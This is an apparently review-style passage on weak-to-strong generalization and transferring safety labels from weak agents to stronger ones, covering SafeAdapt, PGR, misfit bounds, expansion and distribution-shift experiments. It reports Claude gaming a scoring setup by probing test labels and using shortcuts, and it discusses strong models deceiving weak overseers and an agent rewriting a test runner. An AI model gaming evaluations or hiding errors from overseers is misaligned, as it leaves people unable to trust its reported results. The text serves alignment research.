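Haroon and Fleming could only get a guarantee about the policies themselves by running them. With 2,000 new episodes for each trained policy, they could certify that the expected cost was within budget on 10 of the 15 tasks. Running the policies is harmless in a simulator, but a real strong agent would have to act before anyone knew whether it was safe.

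### Certified updates when every danger is known

Anisimov and colleagues do guarantee that an updated policy stays safe in states it has never visited, but their method, SafeAdapt, needs far more information than a weak agent's records. It starts with a safe policy for one task and trains it for a second task without losing its safety on the first. The guarantee has four conditions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
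- Someone can say, for every state and action, whether the next state could be unsafe.
- Every state with an unsafe action also has a safe one.
- The original policy is safe by a sufficient margin, and the updated policy always takes its most probable action.

SafeAdapt first lists every state that has an unsafe action. It then computes a range for each of the network's weights. Any combination of weights within these ranges gives the safe actions in each listed state enough total probability that the most probable action is safe. For example, if three safe actions together have more than three quarters of the probability, at least one has more than a quarter, and any unsafe action has less than a quarter. After every training step on the new task, SafeAdapt moves any weight outside its range back to the nearest allowed value.

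Anisimov and colleagues created a second task in Frozen Lake, a grid on which an agent must avoid holes, by moving the holes. After ordinary training on the second task, the agent avoided the first task's holes in only 10% of runs. It avoided them in 60% of runs with EWC, a standard method that discourages changes to important weights, and in 100% with SafeAdapt. The agent still reached the first task's goal in 90% of runs with SafeAdapt, 30% with EWC and none with ordinary training. All three methods solved the second task perfectly, though on the largest grid SafeAdapt did slightly worse because the allowed ranges restricted what the agent could learn.

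The guarantee covers only the first task. On the second, the agent learns to avoid the new holes in the ordinary way. The guarantee holds in every state of the first task that the updated policy reaches, because the list of dangers includes states that the original policy never reached. Such a list is easy to make for a grid of 16 squares, where a simple rule can identify every move towards a hole, but a coding agent has far too many possible states and commands to list.

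SafeAdapt's labels also avoid the problem with the password file, because they depend only on what an action can lead to in the next step, not on what the agent does later. Misusing a password would be unsafe for both agents, and opening the file would be safe for both if nothing harmful could follow immediately. But someone would have to recognise every form of misuse in advance, including forms that the weak agent never attempted.

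## Can a strong model learn more than its weak labeller knows?

SafeAdapt's list of dangers has to be correct, but real judges make mistakes, and a weak labeller probably makes more of them. Even so, a strong model trained on a weak labeller's faulty labels often becomes more accurate than the labeller, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization.

### The original experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. They used a small language model in place of the human judge and a large one in place of the superhuman system. For each task they followed four steps:

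1. Fine-tune the small model on half of the training data, using the true labels. This model is the weak labeller.
2. Have it label the other half.
3. Fine-tune the large model on those labels alone. This model is the student.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model can do.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far the student gets from the labeller's accuracy towards the ceiling:

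PGR = (student − labeller) / (ceiling − labeller)

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its labeller, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as a model trained on true labels. In one of the team's side experiments, AlexNet, an old image classifier, labelled pictures for students built on newer vision models. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. The better student was right 64.2% of the time, compared with 74.9% when trained on true labels, so its PGR was 7.6/18.3, or 0.42. A student built on a weaker vision model reached 60.7%, compared with 63.7% when trained on true labels, which gave it a higher PGR of 0.58. PGR is therefore a poor guide to which student makes fewer mistakes.

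### Results on language, chess and reward modelling

In the main experiments, all the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.)

The team got its best results on 22 standard language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, which it turned into yes-or-no questions. Even with very weak labellers, students recovered more than 20% of the gap, and the largest students often recovered more than half. PGR rose with the size of both the labeller and the student.

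On chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move, PGR was close to zero with the smallest labellers but could exceed 0.4 when labeller and student were closer in size. For a given labeller, larger students recovered less of the gap. Training in stages, with each model labelling puzzles for a slightly larger one, improved the results. The same approach brought only small improvements on the language tasks and none in reward modelling.

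Reward modelling is the closest of the three to safety labelling. The model had to predict which of two chatbot responses a person preferred, using data from the training of ChatGPT's own reward models. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. PGR rose by 0.1 to 0.2 when the team first trained the student to reproduce all the responses in the data, good and bad, without the preferences. Stopping the later training at the best point raised PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4, but finding that point required the true labels. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

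### The auxiliary confidence loss

Stopping training early helps because a student gradually learns its labeller's mistakes. In reward modelling, when the labeller was much smaller than the student, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training set.

To counter this, the team added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for trusting its own answers. The effect is to train it towards a mixture:

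target = (1 − α) × labeller's probability + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the labeller gives a 0.3 probability that a command is unsafe, and the student gives 0.8. Ordinary training pulls the student down towards 0.3. With α = 0.75, the value for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student's estimate barely changes. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the student learns mainly from the labeller at first.

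With the smallest labeller and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, as one might expect from a method that reinforces the student's own predictions. The rounding also requires knowing how common each answer is. The language datasets were balanced, so the team set the threshold to round exactly half of each batch up to 1. Unsafe actions are usually much rarer than that, and a developer would have to estimate their frequency from the weak labels.

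### What the student brings from pretraining

Burns and colleagues' explanation is that the student already has most of the knowledge it needs. A model that can write complicated code should have some internal representation of whether code does what the user asked. The labels then only have to indicate which of the student's concepts the task is about, and labels that are right most of the time may be enough. Mistakes that match none of them are harder to learn.

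The team tested this by changing the kind of mistake while keeping the labels' accuracy the same. When the mistakes were random, the student became substantially more accurate than the labels. When the labeller used a subset of the student's own internal features, so that the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly, the student improved little on the labels. In the most extreme test, they gave the labeller's answer in a sentence added to every question. The average PGR fell to 0.002 with ordinary training and 0.046 with the confidence loss.

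This is a serious concern for human labels, because a model trained on human writing may be very good at predicting what a human judge will think, mistakes included. In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of the labeller's mistakes than smaller ones did, but those were a small model's mistakes, which nothing in pretraining had taught them to imitate. The researchers accept that this may make their results too optimistic, and that the pretraining text probably contained questions like those in the tests, which would make the right answers easier to bring out. The image experiment partly addresses this, because the newer vision models had seen no classification labels in pretraining, yet the students still beat AlexNet.

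*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about pretraining. The researchers repeated the experiment on copies of two language models saved at intervals during pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. A 1B model from the same family labelled pairs of responses for harmlessness or helpfulness, and the student was a single linear layer trained on top of the frozen larger model. With roughly the first 15 copies of Pythia, the student essentially failed to beat its labeller. Its accuracy then improved with further pretraining before levelling off and fluctuating.

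A student's success correlated closely with how well a linear classifier could read the relevant concept from the saved model's internal activity. For Pythia on harmlessness, this measure explained about 90% of the variation in success, and it was a better predictor than the usual measure of pretraining progress. Some of that correlation is expected, since the student was itself a linear classifier reading the same activity. Yao and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that a student starting from random weights can fail even with true labels, while one that starts close enough to the right answer improves until the labeller's bias stops it. They acknowledge that other theoretical work produces weak-to-strong generalization without pretraining, so their conclusion is specific to language models.

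For safety labels, this suggests that a weak judge can teach a strong model to recognise kinds of harm the strong model already represents well. It gives less reason to expect success with harms that rarely appear in the pretraining text.

### When disagreement measures improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions the student improves on its labeller by at least the amount that the two disagree:

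student's error ≤ labeller's error − misfit

The misfit is the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the labels it trained on. The theorem has five conditions:

- The labels are numbers, and errors are squared differences.
- The functions that the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. This holds if training adjusts only a final linear layer.
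- The true function is in that set.
- The student finds the function in the set that is closest to the labels.
- The misfit and both errors are averages over the same distribution of examples.

Suppose two equally common commands do the same damage in different words, and each has a true harm score of 1. The student's pretrained features don't distinguish them, so it has to give both the same score. If the labeller scores them 1 and 0.4, the student fits those labels best by scoring both 0.7. The labeller's error is (0 + 0.36)/2 = 0.18, the misfit is 0.09, and the student's error is 0.09, which equals the theorem's upper bound.

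The proof takes only a few lines. Write the difference between truth and labels as (truth − student) + (student − labels), square it, and average over the data:

labeller's error = student's error + misfit + 2 × average of (truth − student)(student − labels)

The last term can't be negative. If it were, moving the student's function slightly towards the truth would bring it closer to the labels. By convexity, the student could have learned this intermediate function, which contradicts the condition that it had already found the function closest to the labels. Dropping the term gives the theorem.

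Disagreement is a good sign only if the student's concepts suit the task. Suppose the two commands differ, with true scores of 1 and 0.4, and the labeller gets both right. The student still gives both 0.7, and the same misfit of 0.09 is now all error. In simulations where Charikar and colleagues swapped the strong and weak models, the misfit likewise matched the accuracy the student lost. The student also can't correct a mistake that fits its concepts. If both commands are harmful, with true scores of 1, but the labeller gives them 0.4, the student copies those labels exactly, so the misfit is zero and the error stays at 0.36.

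In simulations and in tests on predicting molecular properties, the gain was close to the misfit. A more general version of the theorem adds error terms for limited data and for a true function that the student can only approximate. These terms can be significant. For one set of molecules, the labeller's error minus the misfit was 0.90 in the best case, but the student's actual error was 1.07.

Safety labels are often categories rather than numbers. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with cross-entropy, the loss most classifiers use. It also relaxes the convexity condition by letting the student be a weighted average of k models, which adds an error term that shrinks to zero as k grows.

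The gain also has an upper limit. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves for classification that the student's error can differ from the labeller's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. A student that copies its labeller perfectly therefore can't improve on it, yet ordinary training rewards this copying. This helps to explain why the confidence loss and early stopping work.

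### Claude's search for better methods

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes Claude's attempt to improve on the existing methods. The task was to judge which of two chat responses was better. The labeller was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which is about eight times as large. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each given a different and deliberately vague starting idea, then worked for five days and shared their findings on a forum. They reached a PGR of 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

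The researchers then applied Claude's two best methods to new tasks. The best one achieved a PGR of 0.94 at checking mathematical solutions and 0.47 at checking code, still double the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. In the project's technical report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain that the second method relies heavily on the strong model's answers before fine-tuning, which were much poorer on code.

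The team also tested one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the gain was only half a point and not statistically significant. Anthropic's announcement calls this the most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on chat, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested on the production system. The method they identify estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, combines that estimate with the strong model's own prediction, and trains on the result. On the production data, the strong model's predictions gave too little signal to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of eliciting those predictions was too simple.

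Claude also found several ways to score well without solving the problem:

- In mathematics, it noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the labeller and chose that answer.
- In coding, it ran the programs against tests and read off which ones worked.
- It grouped programs by which language model had written them and used each group's record to judge them.
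- It changed its answer to one test question at a time and watched whether the PGR rose, which revealed the true label.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries of this kind. Even so, Claude could submit an unlimited number of answers for scoring, so some of the 0.97 may come from fitting the test set. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence that the best method works. The third shortcut also shows a risk in reusing safety labels, because a classifier that judges programs by their author has learned nothing that would help with a new model's programs.

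### What the standard design leaves out

In Burns and colleagues' main experiments, the labelled examples and the test examples came from the same distribution. The student had therefore seen labels, some of them wrong, for the kinds of example it was later tested on. The researchers themselves say this tests noisy labels more than a change in the distribution of examples. Wen and colleagues tested partly on other datasets, but they did not specifically train on a weaker system's behaviour and test on a stronger system's.

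The responses in the reward-modelling data could come from humans or from models stronger than the student, so the labels may already have covered more capable behaviour. Burns and colleagues mention collecting responses only from weaker models, which would have been much closer to the problem of transferring safety labels, but they leave this to future work.

A classifier can have a perfect PGR on the weak agent's actions and still mislabel many of the strong agent's. The earlier classifier that was wrong only about rewriting the test runner was right on 99% of the weak agent's actions. If its labeller was right on 89% of them and the ceiling was also 99%, its PGR would be 1, but it would still mislabel 40% of the strong agent's actions.

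Burns and colleagues ran some side experiments closer to this problem. In one, they fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers and tested them on harder ones. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training. On the hardest puzzles, they did about as well as models with no fine-tuning, or slightly worse.

### Extending labels to unlabelled examples

In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) study a setting where the labeller may decline to judge some examples and the student trains only on the rest. Their theory covers both how the student corrects wrong labels and how it extends labels to the examples the labeller skipped.

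Both depend on neighbours, which are examples similar enough that the student should usually treat them alike, such as paraphrases of the same sentence. The key condition, called expansion, applies to any sufficiently large group of mistakes that the student might make on unlabelled examples. If the group makes up a share p of those examples, its neighbours must make up more than c × p of the correctly labelled ones. With c = 0.8, a student that treats neighbours alike and mislabels 20% of the unlabelled examples must also contradict more than 16% of the correct labels. Training discourages this, so the trained student is unlikely to make such a large group of mistakes.

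Let α be the labeller's error rate and d the share of labelled examples on which the student disagrees with it. If the student always treats neighbours alike, and its mistakes and correct answers both expand in the required way, then

error on unlabelled examples ≤ the larger of q and (d − cα) / (c(1 − 2α))

Here q is the size below which a group need not expand. The bound applies separately to each true category, such as safe and unsafe. With α = 0.10, d = 0.12, c = 0.8 and q = 0.05, the student's error on unlabelled examples is at most about 6%. A more general version allows for a student that treats most, but not all, neighbours alike.

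A similar bound covers the labelled examples, with c now measuring how correctly labelled examples connect to wrongly labelled ones. It guarantees that the student beats its labeller only if d is less than 1.5 × cα. This requires the student to fit the labels fairly well and the wrongly labelled examples to have many correctly labelled neighbours.

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews with a crude labeller. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and gave no label if the counts were equal. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into numerical features. The table shows the student's worst result from five training runs.

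| True category | Labeller's error | Student's error, labelled reviews | Student's error, unlabelled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the mistakes on negative reviews but made no net corrections on positive ones, where the measured expansion was lower (0.50 against 0.85). The bounds correctly predicted this difference. On unlabelled reviews of both kinds, the student was much more accurate than chance. Its pretrained features were essential, because a student given only which words each review contained could match the labels perfectly by detecting "incredible" and "horrible", and that rule would give it no basis for classifying a review that contained neither word.

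### How far expansion bridges the gap

Unlike the earlier density-ratio bounds, Lang and colleagues' bound still works for actions that the weak policy never takes, because it relies on similarity between labelled and unlabelled examples rather than on overlap between the policies. This similarity condition, called expansion, formalizes the assumption that tampering with a test runner resembles other tampering that experts have labelled. Expansion is plausible when a strong agent does familiar things in unfamiliar ways, such as editing a function in a new style, and it may cover most of the gap in such cases.

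The bound doesn't cover a kind of action with no labelled neighbours. Suppose that rewriting the test runner is unsafe, that rewrites make up 10% of the strong agent's unsafe unlabelled actions, and that nothing similar has a label. If q is below 10%, the expansion condition requires a group this large to have labelled neighbours, so the condition fails and there is no bound. If q is 10% or more, the condition can hold, but the bound allows an error of at least 10%, so the student could be wrong about every rewrite.

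A developer could loosen the definition of a neighbour until the rewrites had some. But commands that look alike can differ greatly in harm. The commands to delete a temporary folder and to delete a customer database might differ by a single word, and a student that treated them alike would get one of them wrong. The film reviews were an easy case in this respect, because a paraphrase could turn an unlabelled review into a labelled one by adding or removing one of two words, usually without changing the review's meaning.

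Expansion is also hard to verify for a strong agent's new actions, where it matters most. Lang and colleagues show that one can estimate it from a limited sample, but the sample needs true labels, including for examples that the labeller skipped. The developer lacks those labels for the new actions. The theory also assumes that each example has one correct label. If opening a password file is safe for the weak agent and unsafe for the strong one, the two cases are perfect neighbours, and the student will carry over the wrong label with high confidence.

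## Does weak-to-strong learning hold up on safety data and under shift?

Nobody can check the expansion condition on unlabelled actions, so the evidence for weak-to-strong learning on safety data comes from experiments. In most of them, the strong student beats its weak labeller, even on data from a new source. But the student can be much less accurate than a model trained on labels from that source.

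### Safety tasks with matched data

*A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2024) used three small, old language models, GPT-1 and two sizes of GPT-2. In the safety task, GPT-2 small taught GPT-2 medium to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones. The data contained 6,421 unsafe and 5,047 safe prompts. The labeller scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and a model trained on correct labels 0.863, which gives a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.18. When several labellers voted on each prompt, the student's score rose to 0.754, but the PGR fell to 0.17 because the labels had improved too.

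In the toxicity task, the models continued a piece of text, and an automatic scorer rated how toxic the result was. The average score was 0.259 for the labeller, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the model trained on the original data. The paper reports a PGR of 0.373, but its formula gives 0.63, and 0.37 is the share of the gap that remained. The student also improved on its labeller in the legal task, which was to decide whether an excerpt from a privacy policy was relevant to a question.

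The safety gain is small, and it is weak evidence about coverage because the training and test prompts came from the same collections. The experiment shows how well a student resists wrong labels on familiar material. The labels also describe prompts, regardless of which model answers them, so changing the policy would not make a label wrong.

*Generalizing Trust* (2025) reports a more encouraging result with the Pythia models. The weak models were trained with added constraints, such as fairness between groups or robustness to altered text, and the strong models were then trained on their outputs. When both the weak and strong models had such constraints, the strong ones were fairer and more robust than the weak ones.

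### When the labeller meets unfamiliar data

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained weak labellers on one kind of data and had them label another. The student trained and was tested on the second kind, so only the labellers faced a distribution shift. Developers might well reuse safety labels this way, by training a judge on the weak agent's labelled records and having it label the strong agent's actions.

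In one experiment, AlexNet labelled photographs that the researchers had degraded in 19 ways, such as blur, fog and noise. A student model trained on those labels was less accurate than AlexNet on 11 of the 19. With one kind of blur, AlexNet was right 9.6% of the time and the student 7.8%, whereas the same student trained on correct labels reached 31.8%. AlexNet's labels for these blurred photographs were extremely poor, and it probably made the same mistakes repeatedly, which makes them easy for a student to learn.

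Natural shifts did less damage. In three image collections, the new data came from different camera locations, a different hospital and a different period, respectively. The student did worse than its labeller only on the data from a different period, by half a percentage point, but the average PGR was only 0.02. On language tasks, the student beat its labeller in every shifted test.

One of those tests used safety data. Qwen2.5-0.5B learned from the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF, then judged the harmlessness pairs, and the student, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on those judgements. GPT-4o compared each model's replies from before and after training, and preferred the student's new replies 61.4% of the time. The figure was 59.8% for the weak model and 67.0% for a student trained on correct labels, so the PGR was 0.22. The PGR was 0.23 when the weak model had learned from harmlessness comparisons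 instead. These two results don't isolate the effect of the shift, because the shifted test had three times as many training examples. The paper also gives the weak model the same score in both tests, so the PGR doesn't measure how much the shift hurt the weak model.

Jeon and colleagues noticed that labellers which are about equally good on familiar data can differ widely on unfamiliar data. Their remedy, RAVEN, tries to find the good ones:

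1. Train several weak labellers, usually three, that differ only in their random starting points.
2. Train the student on the examples where all the labellers agree, giving each labeller equal weight.
3. Train it on all the examples, using a weighted average of the labellers' predictions. After each batch, adjust the student to fit the labels, and shift weight towards the labellers whose predictions best match the student's.

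RAVEN raised the average PGR from 0.02 to 0.16 on the natural image shifts and from 0.22 to 0.59 on the harmlessness test. The student still fell below its labeller on two of the 19 kinds of degraded photograph. By the end of training, the most accurate labeller usually had the largest weight, even though the method uses no correct labels.

This works if the labellers' agreement is a good sign that they are right. Labellers that all learned from the same weak agent's records could easily share a mistake. If none of them had seen an agent rewrite a test runner, they might all call it safe. RAVEN would then treat the rewrite as an easy example and teach the student the wrong label from the start.

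Some kinds of example can also be present in the data but rare. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study labellers and students trained on data with too few examples from a minority group. They report substantial improvements from retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident. The method requires no information about the groups, but it depends on the student's confidence being a reasonable guide to its accuracy.

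### Moving a reward model to another dataset

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one preference dataset, which was familiar to the labeller, and tested them on others without training on any examples from those. They trained an 8B Llama model on labels from a 1B Llama model, and an 8B Qwen model on labels from a 1.7B Qwen model.

For harmlessness, they used three datasets: the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, and RAIL, which rates responses on several criteria for responsible AI. The weak model learned from half of each dataset's training pairs with their original labels, then labelled the other half for the student. The table shows the Llama results with ordinary training. Each cell gives the weak model's accuracy, then the student's, and in brackets the accuracy of the student model when trained on the original labels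 instead.

| Training data | Test on HH-RLHF | Test on PKU-SafeRLHF | Test on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 70.0 → 73.1 (72.5) | 90.8 → 92.7 (92.6) | 88.5 → 88.5 (90.2) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 61.6 → 64.2 (64.9) | 85.9 → 90.8 (89.3) | 77.0 → 79.2 (81.2) |
| RAIL | 68.6 → 71.1 (70.2) | 93.6 → 95.7 (96.5) | 89.2 → 90.2 (91.1) |

On harmlessness, the comparison between student and labeller is fairly reassuring, although Le and colleagues stress how fragile these students are. In 12 tests on a new dataset, across both families, the student beat its labeller 11 times and tied once. The confidence loss from the original weak-to-strong experiments was less dependable, and with it the student did worse than its labeller in four of the 12 tests.

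The accuracies themselves are worrying. On HH-RLHF, the Llama student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF was right 64.2% of the time, compared with 73.1% for the one trained on HH-RLHF. Better labels would hardly have helped, since the large model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's original labels reached only 64.9%.

Le and colleagues measured these two losses separately. Averaged over helpfulness and harmlessness, a model trained on the original labels of a different dataset was 5.2 percentage points less accurate than one trained on the test dataset's own labels. Using a weak model's labels instead lowered accuracy by another 1.15 points. For harmlessness alone, the losses calculated from their accuracies are 2.0 and 1.0 points. The 2.0-point loss is an average of results ranging from a 10.5-point loss to a 7.3-point gain. All the gains were on PKU-SafeRLHF, where models trained on either of the other datasets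 were more accurate than models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself.

### Anchoring internal representations

Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset pulls the student's internal representations towards features peculiar to that dataset. Their remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the student as it was before this training and penalises the student for moving away from it:

loss = error against the weak labels + λ × mean squared change in the final layer's activity

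The penalty applies only to the response tokens, and λ is 0.0001. The frozen copy adds about 14% to the training time, and developers can discard it afterwards. A penalty 100 times as strong kept the representations closer to the original but made the reward model less accurate, so the representations need to change somewhat during training.

Across all tests on new datasets, ANCHOR narrowed the gap to a model trained on the test dataset's own labels from 6.4 to 5.5 points. Nearly all of the remaining gap also occurred with the original labels. On harmlessness, ANCHOR beat ordinary training in most of the 12 tests, but by less than half a point on average. ANCHOR therefore limits the damage from weak labels more than it makes up for missing data.

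Accuracy on pairs can also overstate how well a reward model will work in use. In a helpfulness test, a model trained on one dataset judged pairs from another correctly 69.6% of the time. It picked the best of four responses 45% of the time, or 49% with ANCHOR. The best-of-four accuracy is the relevant one for a developer who uses such a model to choose among a strong policy's drafts.

### A PGR of 1,537.5%

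One student in this study has a PGR of 1,537.5%, which sounds like a spectacular success. It is the Qwen student trained and tested on PKU-SafeRLHF with the confidence loss. The labeller's accuracy was 87.97%, the student's 89.20%, and that of the model trained on the original labels, the supposed ceiling, 88.05%:

PGR = (89.20 − 87.97) / (88.05 − 87.97) = 1.23 / 0.08 = 15.375

The student gained 1.23 points over its labeller, or about 15 of the 1,222 test pairs. Its PGR is huge because the gap between the labeller and the ceiling is only 0.08 points, about one pair. The labeller's and ceiling's scores each varied by 0.4 to 0.5 points between training runs. If the ceiling had been 0.2 points lower, the same student would have had a PGR of about −1,000%. On HH-RLHF, this student was slightly less accurate than its labeller, at 63.2% against 63.6%.

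PGR is informative only when the ceiling is well above the labeller. On safety data the gap is often small, because a small model can already judge easy pairs almost as well as a large one. Plain accuracies, or the student's gain in points, are safer to compare.

### Confident mistakes where the labeller is unsure

Average accuracy doesn't show which of the strong student's mistakes the weak labeller could catch. Osooli and colleagues look for blind-spot errors, which are response pairs where the student's confidence in the correct response is below 0.25 while the labeller's is between 0.25 and 0.75. Confidence ranges from 0 to 1 and is based on how much more probability per token a model assigns to the correct response than to the other one.

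The weak model was a 3B Llama and the strong one an 8B Llama. Each learned either by imitating preferred responses or by reinforcement learning with a reward model, so there were four training pipelines. The table shows blind-spot errors as a share of all of the strong model's errors.

| Weak model's training | Strong model's training | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Imitation | 0.2% | 2.3% |
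| Imitation | Reinforcement | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| Reinforcement | Imitation | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement | Reinforcement | 45.7% | 7.3% |

On both datasets, the share was highest when the strong model was trained with reinforcement learning, but the worst training method for the weak model differed between the datasets. Osooli and colleagues conclude that blind spots depend on the labeller's training as well as the student's. They also found that the share rose with the variance of the strong model's confidence (rank correlation 0.93 across the eight results). They suggest using this variance as an early warning. Some correlation is inevitable, because a model whose confidence always stays near 0.5 can't make confident errors.

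These numbers are weak evidence about students that have learned to judge harm well. The strong models were wrong on 47% to 56% of the 5,000 test pairs, so by this measure they did about as well as a coin toss. The 45.7% figure is also doubtful. It implies that at least 21% of that model's confidences were below 0.25, but the paper's supplement gives them an average of 0.502 and a standard deviation of 0.117, which allow at most 18% to be that low.

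### A bound on the wrong policy's actions

Osooli and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the student's error:

student's error ≤ (√labeller's error + √misfit)²

Errors and misfit are squared differences, as in the misfit theorem. This version doesn't require the student to find the best fit to the labels, but it is much weaker. Its limit on the student's error is never below the labeller's error, so it can't show that the student has improved on the labeller. For example, if the labeller's error is 0.04 and the misfit is 0.01, the limit is (0.2 + 0.1)² = 0.09.

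A more serious drawback for transferring safety labels is that every term in the limit is an average over the weak policy's actions. Suppose the labeller and student both score every action of the weak coding agent, which never rewrites the test runner, perfectly. The labeller's error and the misfit are then zero, and so is the limit. But the strong agent rewrites the test runner 40% of the time. If the student gives this action a harm score of 0 and the true score is 1, its error on the strong agent's actions is 0.40. Multiplying the limit by the largest density ratio would extend it to the strong policy, but that ratio is infinite here.

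The values the paper reports for its limit are further removed from safety. Osooli and colleagues had no true rewards, so they used the weak model's confidence in the response that people preferred. If the weak model were confidently wrong about a harmful response, it would distort the quantity meant to reveal its mistakes.

### Does confident error count as deception?

Osooli and colleagues call their measure "blind-spot deception", a term from *Super(ficial)-alignment*. In that paper, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue that strong models may deceive weak ones by behaving well in areas within the weak model's knowledge and badly elsewhere.

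Yang and colleagues trained students on a weak model's harmlessness labels together with a conflicting goal. In the explicit version of the conflict, the student got an extra reward for preferring the harmful response whenever it leaned toward that response. In the other version, the student also trained on helpfulness data. The models ranged from small versions of GPT-2 to Mistral-7B, with further tests on Llama models up to 70B.

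They then took the test pairs that the student judged correctly without the conflict but wrongly with it. The deception score is the share of these pairs on which the weak model's confidence in the right answer was below 0.75 and the confidence of the strong model trained on correct labels was at least 0.75. In the reward-modelling tests, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, with some above 0.5, and they rose as the capability gap widened.

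A positive score is weak evidence, because a conflicting goal that damaged answers at random would also damage some in this region. Yang and colleagues' better argument is that the score grew faster than the region as the strong model improved, so the damage was concentrated there. They infer that stronger models are more prone to deceive.

But the training loss can produce this pattern by itself. Let q be the labeller's confidence in the harmless response. In the explicit version, the extra reward has a weight of 0.5 and applies only when the student's own confidence is below 0.5. In that range, the loss is lowest when the student's confidence is q/1.5. If q is 0.9, the minimum would be at 0.6, so training pushes the student back to the right answer. If q is 0.6, the minimum is at 0.4, and the student can settle on the wrong answer. The dividing line is q = 0.75, the same threshold below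 which Yang and colleagues count the labeller as not knowing the answer. Errors would therefore collect below that threshold even if the student had no information about what its labeller could detect.

The explanation is less exact when the conflict comes from helpfulness data, but something similar probably happens. An unsure labeller gives weak or mistaken guidance, which other training can easily override. This would also fit Yang and colleagues' finding that training only on confident, correct labels didn't lower the scores, since removing the unsure labels leaves the student with no guidance on those examples. Adding an intermediate-sized model between labeller and student did lower the scores, as one would expect if better guidance mattered.

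Deceiving someone normally means acting to give them a false belief. To show that a student does this, an experiment would have to change what the overseer can check while keeping the labels the same, and see whether the student's behaviour changes. Neither study did this, and Osooli and colleagues say their measure doesn't prove strategic intent. Yang and colleagues also looked at students with no conflicting goal and acknowledge that they can't separate deception from the effect of wrong labels. "Blind-spot error" is a more accurate name on this evidence. These errors are dangerous whatever their cause, because a weak overseer reviewing the student's judgements is least likely to notice them.

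### From a new dataset to a stronger policy

Changing the dataset differs from changing to a stronger policy. When Le and colleagues moved a reward model from one dataset to another, the prompts, the writers of the responses and the labelling rules all changed at once, and they say their results can't separate these causes. A developer who replaces a weak chat model with a strong one can keep the prompts and the labelling rules, so mainly the responses change.

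Their closest test of a change of policy is training on PKU-SafeRLHF, whose answers came from 7B or 8B Alpaca models, and testing on HH-RLHF, where a 52B model wrote most of the harmlessness responses. With the original labels, accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points in both model families. In the opposite direction, accuracy was 3 to 5 points higher than after training on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. HH-RLHF also has longer prompts, full conversations and noisier labels, any of which could explain the difference, so these results don't establish that labels transfer better from strong models to weak ones than from weak to strong.

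Le and colleagues' separation of the two losses carries over best because it doesn't depend on what caused the shift. Correct labels from one source can leave a large gap on another, and a better labeller can't close it. The size of the gap does not carry over. It might be smaller for a new policy that answers the same prompts in a similar way, or much larger for an agent, since these datasets contain only text replies and none of the new situations a more capable agent reaches.

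Jeon and colleagues' setup also applies when a judge trained on a weak agent's records labels a strong agent's actions. Their language results suggest that a student trained on the judge's labels will usually do at least as well as the judge, but if the judge is poor, the student may still be poor too. The blind-spot and deception studies used responses from the same dataset for training and testing, so they provide evidence about faulty labels but not about missing ones.

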